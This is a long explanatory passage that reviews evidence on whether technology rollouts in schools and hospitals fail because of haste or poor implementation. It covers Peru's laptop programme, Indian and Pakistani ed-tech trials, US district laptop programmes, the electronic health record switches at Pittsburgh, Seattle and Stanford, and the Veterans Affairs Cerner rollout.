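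The programme may have slowed some pupils down a little, but the evidence that it kept anyone from finishing school is weak. Each year about 87% of pupils in control schools moved up a grade, and the share in laptop schools was 1 percentage point lower. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but it only just passes a looser test after a correction for testing more than one outcome. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reported that pupils in laptop schools were 2.2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, though with a caution about multiple testing. In the version published in 2025, the estimated effects on completing primary and secondary school were not statistically significant.

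In November 2013 the researchers surveyed 140 of the schools. Pupils with laptops were much better at using the XO laptop (by 0.4 standard deviations), but only slightly better at using ordinary computers and no better at using the internet. The 15-month trial had found a borderline significant gain of 0.11 standard deviations on tests of general reasoning and mental speed, but the later survey did not confirm it.

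About 63% of teachers in the laptop schools said they had received training on the XO, against 28% in the control schools. Yet their digital skills were no better than those of control-school teachers, and they used computers in class for only about 4.5 hours a week, against 3.7 hours in control schools. By the time of the survey, the control schools were just as likely to own at least one XO, so the comparison is between classrooms with plenty of laptops and classrooms with a few.

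### Haste, training or the machine

Peru's rollout was fast, taking the laptop schools from no laptops to one per pupil within a year. If haste did the damage by leaving teachers no time to prepare, results should have improved as teachers caught up in later years. Eight years of test scores show no improvement, so haste alone does not explain the failure. It could still have contributed, because a rushed start can do lasting harm if nobody corrects the early problems. No group of schools received the same laptops slowly, after a year of preparation, for comparison.

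The weak use of laptops in lessons looks like poor implementation, and the obvious remedy is to train teachers, but Peru trained many of them without changing their lessons much. Only about 35 in every 100 teachers in the laptop schools were trained because of the programme, so even a useful course would have raised the average only a little. Teachers in those schools scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on XO skills, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. If the course caused all of it, the teachers trained because of the programme gained on average about 0.16 ÷ 0.35, or nearly half a standard deviation, so the course may well have taught them to operate the XO. Specialists who visited schools afterwards also helped more with repair and maintenance than with teaching.

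How pupils used the laptops points to another cause. In the 15-month trial, 82% of pupils with laptops had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26% of the others, so the laptops were being used. Cristia and colleagues also collected the laptops' records of recent sessions, in which about 45% of the applications pupils opened were standard tools such as the word processor and the browser, 18% were games and 14% were for music. The researchers attribute the lack of progress in mathematics and language partly to the lack of software for those subjects, and partly to the lack of clear instructions about which activity served which part of the syllabus.

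The hardware mostly held up in that trial. About 13% of the laptops malfunctioned, owners got around half of those repaired, and 0.3% were stolen. Fear of damage limited use more than damage did. Because the government would not replace broken or stolen laptops, some head teachers kept them all at school, and some parents preferred not to have them at home.

The XO was a sound computer, but it was incomplete as a tool for improving learning, which was why Peru had bought it. The government was partly responsible, because it chose the applications from a long list. A gifted teacher could have built good mathematics lessons around a calculator and a word processor, but a programme that relies on every teacher to do this leaves out much of what it was meant to provide.

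### What the internet added

Another Peruvian programme gave schools an internet connection. *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho, 2023) reports a very different effect on the same second-grade tests. The details are in an earlier version (Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone, 2021), which covers about 23,300 primary schools and 2.3 million pupils.

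| Gain in second-graders' scores (standard deviations) | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First year after connection | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| Five years after connection | 0.111 | 0.063 |

These gains also built up in schools rather than in individual children, so a second-grader at a school that had been online for five years did better than one at a school that had just connected. The figures show a slow climb, without the dip of a J-curve. According to the published abstract, studying only the short run would have led to different conclusions.

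The economists attribute the climb largely to hiring. By the fifth year, a connected school was 30% more likely to have a teacher with formal computer training than before it went online. The programme officially included teacher training but put little emphasis on it in practice, so schools recruited teachers who already had the skills. This was the kind of complementary investment that produced gains in electrified factories. The trained teachers arrived gradually, as the gains did, but schools that managed to hire them may have been improving in other ways too.

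Officials gave priority to larger schools that had electricity and a secure computer room, rather than connecting schools at random. To limit the resulting bias, the economists used an event study, a method related to difference-in-differences that compares each school's results before and after it was connected. They found that schools had not been improving faster than others before they were connected, and the result held after adjusting for new textbooks, computers and buildings. This is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence on laptops. The laptop trial also covered a different kind of school, small rural ones where one teacher taught several grades. Cueto and colleagues accept that the internet itself might explain the difference in results, but they think the setting or the research method could too.

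Home internet access without school involvement seems to do little for academic achievement. *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment in Lima that gave children laptops and free internet access at home. The children became better at using computers and the internet, but their mathematics and reading scores did not improve.

Uruguay, the second-largest customer of One Laptop per Child with 585,000 machines, took the programme nationwide. Cristia and colleagues describe an early comparison of 27 Uruguayan schools that found gains in mathematics and language. A later study by María Lucía Yanguas, summarised by Cueto and colleagues, compared age groups with more or less exposure to the programme as children. She found no effect on finishing secondary school or entering higher education, and some sign that students moved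 from science and technology degrees towards social science. Neither study could use random assignment, and the two measured different outcomes at different ages, so the Uruguayan evidence can't establish whether a national programme does better than Peru's.

### Giving the software a timetable and a supervisor

Several trials have tested software that, unlike the applications on the XO, teaches a school subject. Mindspark, an Indian program, tests each pupil and then sets exercises at that pupil's level. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) found that the average eighth-grader in the schools it studied in Rajasthan did mathematics at a fourth-grade level, so lessons that follow the official textbook are too advanced for most pupils.

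*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) tested Khan Academy, a free online platform of videos and exercises, in another Indian state, Uttar Pradesh. *Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of delivering similar material in Pakistan. Every row below comes from a randomised trial.

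| How pupils got the material | Compared with | Effect on scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mindspark at after-school centres, with dedicated staff | No extra teaching | +0.37 in mathematics after 4.5 months |
| Mindspark in school, replacing some lessons, with a lab assistant | Ordinary lessons | +0.22 in mathematics after 18 months |
| Khan Academy with a full-time supervisor | Khan Academy without one | +0.33 to +0.44 in mathematics after 31 weeks |
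| Material that teachers used in class (Pakistan) | Ordinary lessons | +0.3 in mathematics and science after 4 months |
| Similar material on pupils' own tablets (Pakistan) | Ordinary lessons | −0.4 |

Much of the after-school gain may have come from the extra hours of study, which the control pupils did not receive. Muralidharan and Singh removed that advantage by moving Mindspark into the school day. In 40 schools chosen by lottery, sessions in a computer lab replaced between a quarter and a half of the mathematics and Hindi lessons, while 40 other schools carried on as usual. A local assistant on about $150 a month kept the computers running and helped pupils log in but did no teaching. Pupils shared computers when there weren't enough. The gains were smaller than at the centres, but they came without any extra time at school. They did not show up in the schools' own exams, probably because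 those cover grade-level material that many pupils had not yet reached.

Replacing lessons with software often produces worse results than this. An earlier Indian study found very large negative effects when computer time replaced good teaching, though the same approach helped when it was added to normal lessons. A Khan Academy programme in Brazil that replaced one lesson a week had no significant effect.

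The trial in Uttar Pradesh comes closest to isolating implementation quality, because pupils in both groups had the same software. Khan Academy had already trained mathematics teachers in the state's boarding schools, set up a helpline and given awards to the keenest schools, but only 44% of the 27,309 registered pupils used the platform at all in the 2023–24 school year. Sessions took place once a month or less, because the teachers had other priorities, the internet connection sometimes failed and registering pupils was slow. For the next year, the researchers randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to get a full-time supervisor, whose only job was to make the sessions happen. The supervisor ran two sessions a week for each class, dealt with faults, kept pupils off the games and followed their progress. Average use was 47 minutes a week in the supervised schools and 7 minutes in the others.

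The result calls for some caution because one of the three researchers works for Khan Academy and more than 40% of registered pupils have no final test score, though at similar rates in both groups. The lower of the two estimates, 0.33, comes from the fuller sample, which includes schools that dropped out or showed signs of cheating on the first test. About 15 of the 37 extra minutes of mathematics practice were outside school hours, so part of the gain reflects additional study. Supervisors also handed out badges, medals and earphones for regular practice. Even so, the result is hard to explain without giving implementation most of the credit. The ordinary training that had failed here was at least as thorough as the week Peru offered its teachers.

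The two Pakistani trials suggest that introducing a useful tool badly can make it harmful. Pupils gained when the material was delivered through their teachers and lost ground when similar material bypassed them. Because each result comes from a separate randomised trial, the contrast between the two is less certain than either result alone.

### A district that prepared and one that hurried

Supporters of school laptops in the United States used to cite Mooresville, North Carolina, a district of seven schools and about 5,800 pupils, as a model. It spent the year before the launch testing its network, letting teachers try the laptops and training them to teach with them. In August 2008 it gave laptops to the high school and one school for younger pupils, and a year later to everyone else from fourth grade up. Teachers changed how they taught, and many set video lectures as homework to free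 class time for exercises. The programme cost about $1 per pupil per day, excluding infrastructure.

The share of Mooresville's pupils who reached the expected standard in state tests rose from 73% to 88%, and national newspapers covered the rise. But scores in neighbouring counties, which had not given every pupil a laptop, rose by about as much, according to The Hechinger Report. *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (Hull and Duch, 2017) used difference-in-differences to remove this shared rise. It found modest effects at first and a gain of 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations in mathematics after four to five years. A gain in reading had faded by the fifth year, and the poorest pupils gained nothing. Because the study evaluated only one district's programme, anything else that happened in Mooresville after 2011 could have affected the result.

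Los Angeles is the standard example of a rushed purchase. In 2013 its school district, the second-largest in the country, set out to quickly give every pupil and teacher an iPad, at an estimated cost of $1 billion including network upgrades, according to Education Week (2015). *Evaluation of the CCTP*, the outside review by the American Institutes for Research, describes a plan for three stages over five years. But according to LA School Report, the first year alone covered 47 schools and 30,490 pupils. That is five times as many pupils as Mooresville had in total.

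The evaluators visited 245 classrooms in May 2014 and saw iPads in use in 48% of them, but only one teacher was using the expensive digital curriculum that the district had bought with the devices. They tied this to the project's ambition, size and speed, and found that district staff had concentrated on handing out devices and paid little attention to teaching with them, according to Education Week's *L.A. District Finds Use of iPad Curriculum Limited* (2014). Their explanation is close to the claim that the programme failed because it was rolled out too fast.

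The curriculum was also unfinished. It lacked high school mathematics and parts of the English course (EdSurge, 2014), so training could not have enabled high school mathematics teachers to use it. In August 2014 the superintendent halted the contract while he was under scrutiny for emails he had exchanged with Apple and the curriculum's publisher, Pearson, before the formal bidding. By then the district had bought 109,000 iPads (Education Week, 2014). Slowing down afterwards only partly fixed the problems. A year later, evaluators still found limited use in class, inadequate support for teachers and patchy internet access (*New report finds ongoing iPad and technology problems at L.A. Unified*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

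Comparing these districts does not show that slow rollouts work. Their speeds were not assigned at random, and they differed in size, product, training and purchasing. The evidence also covers different outcomes, classroom use in Los Angeles and test scores in Mooresville. Mooresville was not especially slow either, taking about two years from first preparations to full coverage. It stood out for what it did before the first laptop arrived. Judged by test scores after its first year, Mooresville's programme would have looked like a failure too.

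### Can "implementation" excuse any failure?

Supporters of school laptops can blame any bad result on how schools used them. As with the J-curve, this explanation is testable only if its supporters say what was missing. Evidence from Peru contradicts two possible answers. Scores did not rise over the following years, as they should have if schools only needed more time, and trained teachers did not teach differently, as they should have if the missing ingredient was a standard training course.

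Adding supervisors in Uttar Pradesh was a fair test of the claim that the rollout was to blame. The researchers specified the supervisors in advance, assigned them by lottery and kept the software the same. If pupils had practised for 47 minutes a week and learned nothing, the software would have been at fault. Nobody has run such a trial with the XO, so supervisors might have made it work, but it had no mathematics course for them to supervise.

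As another safeguard, Muralidharan and Singh suggest that officials monitor Mindspark's own usage records as an early measure of implementation quality, because pupils' gains rose in proportion to the time they spent on the program. Officials could then grade a rollout before any exam results arrive, much as the British team graded its trial of care reviews. Usage time would be a misleading measure for general-purpose laptops, since most Peruvian children used theirs at school every week, but largely for things that no mathematics test would pick up.

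Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025) conclude from a wide review in *Education Technology* that success depends much more on how schools use tools than on which ones they buy. The trials in India and Pakistan support them, but all involved material made for teaching a subject. Peru's experience suggests that the choice of tool matters more than they conclude. The main problem there was that the government bought computers without lessons, and how it introduced them was a smaller problem. Cueto and colleagues still see a case for research on building technology into everyday lessons, perhaps with the help of AI.

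The cost of a school technology should also include the cost of running it well. The lab assistant was the main running cost of Mindspark in Rajasthan, so in the third year the organisers shared one assistant among three or four schools. Pupils then spent less time on the program and the estimated learning gains shrank, though pupils seemed to learn as much per minute as before. Use recovered once the organisers noticed the drop and worked with the schools, according to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*, and by 2024–25 Mindspark was running in more than 2,200 government schools. A ministry that buys the software but won't pay for anyone to run the sessions should expect use closer to the 7 minutes a week in the unsupervised schools in Uttar Pradesh.

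## Did electronic health records harm patients, and does the pace of the switch explain it?

In 2005 doctors at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh reported that introducing new software might have led to patient deaths. The hospital had replaced handwritten orders with computerised ordering, in which doctors enter prescriptions, blood tests and scans on a screen and the software sends them to the pharmacy, the laboratory and the nurses. Managers had hoped to reduce medical errors, but the death rate more than doubled among children transferred from other hospitals.

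Children's hospitals in Seattle and at Stanford University later installed ordering software from the same company, Cerner, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). Neither reported a rise in deaths. Because the software was similar, the three hospitals come closer than most to a controlled comparison of rollouts. Pittsburgh and Seattle were also among the first to adopt such software. *Early adopters of computerized physician order entry in hospitals* (Teufel, Kazley and Basco, 2009) describes a national survey in which only 6% of children's inpatient units used computerised ordering in 2003.

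### Pittsburgh

The hospital switched every department within six days in October 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, compared the 13 months before the switch with the 5 months after it, counting only children who arrived by transfer. The death rate rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394 children) to 6.57% (36 of 548). At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died, roughly 21 fewer than the actual number. After adjusting for other factors affecting survival, the researchers estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the switch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). About 110 children a month arrived in both periods, so a surge of patients does not explain the rise.

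The most likely explanation is that the switch delayed treatment. Before it, doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way. Afterwards they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, explained in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that an order that took seconds on paper could now take 10 to 20 clicks, and that a doctor could not add more orders while the pharmacist was working in the same record. Nurses could previously prepare urgent drugs from a dispensing machine near the bedside, but now every drug had to go through the computer. A nurse then had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it, as The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) describes, and the system sometimes froze.

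The hospital had also changed much more than its software. In a letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed out that managers had moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, given staff new roles and left nurses and doctors further apart while doctors wrote orders. Han's team had suggested that the very rapid rollout might have contributed.

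Haste can explain only some of these delays. The extra clicks came from the software, which Carcillo thought suited general wards but not critically ill children. Managers chose to centralise the pharmacy, and could have made the same mistake in a two-year rollout. More time before go-live might have helped with the lack of working order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for common conditions. But the six days don't include the preparation before the switch.

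The rise in deaths seems to have been temporary. Christopher Longhurst, who led the Stanford project, told Healthcare Innovation that it all came from the first three months, and the magazine reports that Pittsburgh's staff found and reversed the causes. This fits a J-curve, but later improvement cannot make up for deaths the way it can for a factory's lost output.

A month before Han's paper appeared, *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and Friend, 2005) described the same rollout in the same journal as a success. Other work from the hospital had found a significant fall in harm from drugs. Both accounts could be right, because software that catches wrong doses can also delay the right ones. They also show how much people's judgment of an implementation depends on which outcome they know about, as Aiyer and colleagues found in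 their experiments on hindsight.

### Seattle and Stanford

Seattle Children's Hospital switched to electronic ordering about a year after Pittsburgh, so its staff had a chance to learn from Pittsburgh's experience. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) covers 2,533 admissions to the Seattle hospital's intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after its switch. The death rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The standardised mortality ratio, which divides actual deaths by the number predicted from how ill the children were, fell from 0.98 to 0.77.

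Only the transferred children allow a fair comparison with Pittsburgh, and Seattle had just 284 of them. Their death rate fell from 9.6% (12 of 125) to 6.29% (10 of 159). With so few deaths, a rough calculation puts the true change in the odds of death anywhere from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a half. Seattle's figures therefore rule out a tripling like the one in Pittsburgh, but not a smaller increase.

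Stanford's Lucile Packard Children's Hospital began using its electronic system in November 2007. Longhurst's team examined nearly 100,000 discharges from 2001 to 2009 and found that deaths fell from 1.01 to 0.72 per 100 discharges. After adjustment the fall was 20%, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 40%, which only just excludes no change. Friedman (2010) reports that 36 fewer children died over 18 months than the team had estimated from the records of 42 similar hospitals.

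| Hospital | Patients counted | Months after go-live | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Transferred children | 5 | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | All children in intensive care | 13 | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle | Transferred children in intensive care | 13 | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Stanford | All inpatients except obstetric | 18 | 1.01% | 0.72% |

The different starting rates are a reason for caution in comparing the two studies. The Pittsburgh study counted every transferred child, including those who went to an ordinary ward, while the Seattle study counted only those who needed intensive care. In the commentary *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, seven experts on ordering systems called the two studies "almost non-comparable" because both the research designs and the rollouts differed (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006).

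All three studies compare a hospital with its own past, so they can't separate the software's effects from those of other changes made at the same time. In Pittsburgh, those included changes to the pharmacy. At Stanford, they included new staffing in intensive care, a nursing residency and rapid response teams, which rush to patients whose condition is getting worse. Longhurst stressed that his result was a correlation.

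The season could also have distorted Pittsburgh's results, because its five months ran from October to March, when children's illnesses follow a different pattern from the rest of the year. Han's team checked this by comparing matched five-month periods, and the rise remained. Stanford's "before" period lasted almost seven years, and care may have been improving anyway during that time. The comparison with 42 other hospitals partly addresses this.

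Like the Seattle study, a fourth study of children found no rise in deaths. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* (Keene, Ashton and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the increase seen in Pittsburgh would recur among children admitted directly to intensive care at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, which also found no change in deaths in an adult emergency department, reports that Keene's team partly credited careful preparation, adaptation to each unit and extensive technical support.

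### Was it the six days?

Pittsburgh switched fast and saw more deaths, but Stanford's history makes it harder to conclude that slower is safer. Longhurst's team at Stanford had already planned a hospital-wide switch when the Pittsburgh paper appeared. In a 2010 talk covered by Health Imaging's *HIMSS: No universal approach for CPOE activation*, Longhurst recalled that he found the paper "very distressing" and that the team paused to rethink. The team then switched more than 90% of the hospital's beds at once, so for most of the hospital the change was at least as abrupt as in Pittsburgh.

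Stanford moved more slowly for its sickest patients. About 20 intensive care beds switched to electronic records ten months later, and the cardiac intensive care unit was still using paper records when Longhurst gave his talk. *An evidence based approach to activating your EMR*, an article by Longhurst and a colleague in Healthcare Innovation, calls this an "acuity-based" strategy, meaning one based on how severely ill patients are.

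Preparation differed too. In *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010), Longhurst describes 18 months of planning and redesigning how staff worked, followed by trials in which staff used the software alongside paper on real cases. The hospital built 300 order sets and left most of the vendor's warnings switched off, because doctors who see too many warnings stop reading them. Staff also found they could not register critically ill premature babies fast enough to order through the computer, so they kept those babies' orders on paper for six months.

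Pittsburgh had run into the same obstacle, which suggests that the product, or at least the way hospitals had to set it up, was badly suited to emergencies. Stanford's staff noticed the problem and worked around it. Carcillo doubted that any such system could work for patients who need many drugs quickly, and he compared its unseen effects to those of medicines, which regulators test. Longhurst disagreed, citing a simulation study in which the six best hospitals used six different vendors, some of which also supplied the worst hospitals. The study is good evidence that the hospital matters more than the brand, but weaker evidence that the products were sound. In the same simulations, run in 62 hospitals, the systems caught only half of the potentially fatal orders.

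These hospitals' results fit the implementation claim better than the speed claim. But the comparison rests on three hospitals, and Stanford delayed the switch for most of its sickest patients, which is compatible with the view that a fast switch is dangerous where patients need care within minutes. The rollouts also weren't randomized, and a hospital that plans for 18 months probably does many other things well that could explain its results.

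### Seventeen hospitals that switched in a day

Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied a more ordinary group of patients, people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers those aged 65 and over. They found 17 hospitals that had switched to a new electronic record system on a single verifiable date in 2011 or 2012, some from paper and others from an older electronic system. They compared the 90 days before the switch with the 90 days after, using 399 other hospitals in the same regions as controls. The harm in Pittsburgh occurred within the first three months, so a 90-day window should catch a similar problem.

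Barnett told MedCity News (2016) that the team expected "a dramatic spike". At the 17 hospitals, deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, and safety events such as avoidable complications rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per 1,000 admissions. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 19.9% to 19.0%. None of the three changes was significant in a difference-in-differences analysis. Harvard Medical School's *Allaying Fears* reports that the team also found no change among sicker patients, or at hospitals that switched from paper rather than from an older electronic system.

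The study provides much stronger evidence against a large rise in deaths than against a small one. With about 28,000 admissions before go-live and 26,000 after, a rough calculation from the raw death rates gives a range from no change to a rise of about 0.8 percentage points. A rise of 0.4 points would mean about 100 extra deaths across the 17 hospitals in three months. The controls make such a rise less likely but don't rule it out. Even a 0.8-point rise would have increased the death rate by about an eighth, whereas the rate more than doubled among Pittsburgh's transferred children.

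Barnett's study cannot show whether hospitals should switch all at once or in stages because, as NEJM Journal Watch notes, the team excluded hospitals that spread their rollouts over more than a day. A single switch date gave the team a clean break between before and after, but the exclusion left no slower rollouts to compare. Hospitals that switched in a day may also have been unusually well prepared.

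A later and larger study, *Association between Electronic Health Record Implementations and Hospital-Acquired Conditions in Pediatric Hospitals*, used monthly reports from 27 children's hospitals that introduced or changed systems between 2012 and 2022. It found no significant increase, around the time the systems went live, in six kinds of harm that patients suffer in the hospital, including falls, adverse drug events and infections from catheters. The researchers suggest that hospitals have learned from one another how to make the switch.

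Their figures leave more doubt than that conclusion implies. The rate of adverse drug events was 0.05 per 1,000 patient-days before go-live and in the months around it, then rose to 0.11 in the third to seventh months afterwards. The doubling was not statistically significant, and only 21 hospitals had enough data for the comparison. With so few events, the study could have missed a real doubling or shown a false one. It also had no control hospitals and did not count deaths. The researchers cite a recent single-site study in which errors with children's medicines rose just after a change of system and returned to normal within three months.

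### Do records get safer with age?

Most studies of the switch to electronic records stop after a few months, so they cannot show whether the systems bring benefits later. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) followed hospitals from 2008 to 2013. It covered 3,249 hospitals and 15 common conditions in patients aged 65 and over, according to *Health Affairs*, a summary by the study's funder, the John A. Hartford Foundation. The researchers counted the functions each hospital had, such as medication lists, computerised prescribing and automatic advice on treatment.

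Lin and colleagues found that each function a hospital already had when the study began was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year per function as those functions matured. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year. At 0.09 points a year, the initial gap would close in about 15 months.

The study supports the idea that electronic health records improve with use, but it offers no direct evidence that deaths rise when hospitals first switch. The higher death rate was associated with functions that hospitals had fully installed before the study started, so it does not measure what happened during the switch. It might instead reflect early adopters treating sicker patients. Functions that hospitals introduced during the study were associated with falling deaths from the outset. News coverage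 nonetheless presented the results as a J-curve, and *Switch to electronic health records tied to fewer hospital deaths* (Dworetzky, 2018) described a "transition hump" that pushes deaths up before they come down.

The size of the estimated benefit is also a reason for caution. Taken literally, ten functions would take a hospital's death rate from 1.1 points above its rivals' to 3.4 points below in five years. The death rate in Barnett's hospitals was about 7%, so 3.4 points would be about half of all deaths there. Software alone is unlikely to have done that. Hospitals that kept adding functions were probably improving in other ways, and The Rheumatologist notes that the study was not a controlled experiment. Small and non-teaching hospitals gained most, perhaps because large teaching hospitals already had quality programmes that left less to improve.

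Lee, Hall and colleagues found that US hospitals that added technologies faster between 2008 and 2013 performed worse. Both this and Lin's result can be true if each new tool helps once staff know how to use it, but hospitals that buy many at once never give staff time to learn. Neither study observed what staff did, so this explanation is a guess.

Older evidence suggests that electronic records did slightly more good than harm before the government began paying for them. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) compared outcomes at 708 hospitals in the two years before and the two years after adoption, using data from 2000 to 2007. Patients stayed about a tenth of a day less and deaths within 30 days fell slightly, but more patients had to return to hospital. A later meta-analysis, *Effect of electronic records on mortality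 among patients*, pooled studies from several countries and found 5% lower odds of death with electronic records. Many of those studies tested single features, such as an alert for a dangerous infection, and careful tests of one feature are a poor guide to what happens when a hospital replaces its whole record system.

Pittsburgh's experience therefore looks like a rare and serious failure, and probably a real one. There is no good evidence that electronic records raised death rates at American hospitals overall, and some evidence that they lowered them slightly. There is even less evidence that faster switches killed more patients, because the only large study of deaths around the time of the switch examined fast switches alone and found no clear rise. Small increases at particular hospitals could have gone unnoticed.

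### What the subsidies did to the pace

The hospitals Barnett studied went live during a national rush to adopt electronic records. The HITECH Act set a timetable for hospitals and doctors to show "meaningful use" of their records, which included having doctors enter a set share of their orders on the computer. It paid those who met the timetable and, from 2015, cut Medicare payments to those who did not. By September 2010, according to Today's Hospitalist, hospitals were scrambling to get ordering systems online in time to qualify.

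Electronic records spread quickly, though it is hard to put one number on the pace. Speaking in 2010, Longhurst put the share of hospitals with computerised ordering at 10%. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* (Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2011, hospitals with full record systems treated 41.3% of the patients in six large states, and hospitals with no electronic records treated only 3.5%. Those figures measure different things, and many hospitals had bought parts of a system before the law passed. By the mid-2010s adoption was widespread. The subsidies almost certainly made this happen sooner, but a count of adopters before and after the law cannot show by how many years.

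The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank that is very critical of the industry, argues that the law produced "a rush to adopt" products that were awkward to use and could not share information. In its account, lawmakers paid for purchases but did not fund staff training or set rules for testing or monitoring the software, so the money rewarded speed and did little for implementation quality. The rush also favoured established vendors, which already had products to sell, and let them charge high prices.

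Longhurst also complained in 2010 that federal money rewarded hospitals for installing systems "faster, rather than properly". If only a tenth of hospitals have a system, he argued, there are not enough experienced people to install it in the rest at the same time. Stanford had borrowed staff from other children's hospitals, which isn't possible when every hospital is switching at once. This is the best argument that the timetable did damage, because it explains how even a hospital with a generous training budget could have struggled to find trainers.

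### Awkward software and clinicians' time

The deadlines cannot have caused all the problems that people blame on them. Carcillo counted 10 to 20 clicks per order in software that Pittsburgh installed in 2002, seven years before the subsidies, and CEPR itself traces complaints from doctors and nurses back to the 1990s. The rush probably spread awkward software to many more hospitals before anyone had improved it, and a hospital that has spent heavily on a system and moved its records into it cannot easily switch. But a slower programme would have helped only if vendors had used the extra time to make better products.

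Earlier rules on data sharing would probably have helped more than later deadlines, because vendors had plenty of time to make sharing work but little incentive to do so. The law made sharing records between systems a central requirement, yet the leading vendors often blocked it or charged high fees for connections, because a hospital that cannot easily move its data is less likely to change supplier. Congress did not set standards for sharing until the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and officials issued the final rules in 2020. Fifteen years after the subsidies began, CEPR found that observers were still calling data exchange "promising".

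Better data exchange might not save many lives by itself. *Electronic sharing of diagnostic information and patient outcomes* found lower pneumonia mortality at hospitals that shared test reports within their own group, but higher heart failure mortality at those that shared reports with outside hospitals. Outside sharing itself is unlikely to explain the higher mortality, because hospitals that do more of it may treat more patients whose care is scattered among several providers. The researchers concluded that improving communication between different systems may matter more than sharing more data.

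There is much stronger evidence that electronic records added to clinicians' workload than that they caused deaths. CEPR's review of several decades of research describes doctors who spend excessive time at the computer instead of with patients, then finish their notes at home. Records fill up with copied and outdated text, which takes longer to read and can mislead the next doctor. Many nurses and doctors find the systems onerous, and CEPR links the growing clerical work to high and rising rates of quitting. Lin's study had reassuring results on safety, but one of its co-authors, Julia Adler-Milstein, acknowledged in UCSF (2018), her university's account of the study, that there had been "a lot of frustration" with electronic records.

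The switch itself causes some of that burden. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of 40 publications about hospitals and clinics that changed systems, found mixed effects, with most of the evidence coming from single sites with strong research departments. A companion overview, *Advancing the Science of Electronic Health Record Transitions*, concluded that the difficulty for clinicians "seems universal". If careful, well-resourced hospitals struggle too, haste cannot be the only reason. *Making IT work*, an official review for England's health service, advised regulators to tolerate short-term slowdowns after a new system starts up, while treating patient safety as non-negotiable.

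A temporary slowdown is a different problem from a lasting clerical load. A surgeon who has used the same system for ten years has had as much time to adjust as a slower rollout could have given her. If her notes still take two hours every evening, the remedy is to change the software or reduce what she has to record.

Record systems also fail long after staff have learned to use them. In a federal survey that Healthcare Dive describes, 59% of hospitals had an unplanned outage of their records in 2014, and about a quarter of those delayed care as a result. Hospitals need a plan for outages even if they installed their systems slowly.

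The evidence on workload does not compare clinicians at hospitals that switched quickly with clinicians at hospitals that switched slowly to the same system, so it cannot separate the effect of the pace from the effect of the software. US veterans' hospitals introduced one system at two speeds, so evidence from them comes closer to separating the two effects.

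## What happened when US veterans' hospitals introduced one system at two speeds?

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the largest health systems in the United States, with more than 9 million patients. Its own record software, VistA, is over 30 years old, and the department abandoned three attempts to modernise it before choosing a commercial replacement in 2017. It picked the Cerner system that the military was already installing. Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022, had also supplied the ordering software in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford.

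*VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, gives the dates of the early switches. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, went first in October 2020. After a review, the department resumed in 2022 with Walla Walla in March, Columbus in April, and Roseburg and White City in June. It halted the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians kept reporting that the system fell short, except at a North Chicago hospital it shares with the military, which switched in March 2024. The rollout restarted in April 2026 with four Michigan hospitals, and nine more sites followed.

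| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2020 to March 2024 | Six months of 2026 |
| Sites that switched | 6 | 13 |
| Average pace | One every seven months | Just over two a month |
| Most sites in one month | 2 | 4 |

On these averages, the second phase was about 15 times as fast as the first. But four of the first six sites switched between March and June 2022, about one a month, and the pace in 2026 was only double that.

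### Orders that went nowhere

The best-documented fault of the first phase was that some orders never reached the clinic or laboratory. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, traces the fault to a drop-down list. A doctor who ordered a scan or a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from this list, which included locations that Cerner had not matched to that kind of order in the software. If the doctor picked one of those, the software accepted the order as successful but sent it to a holding list, the "unknown queue", which hospital staff did not know about and could not open.

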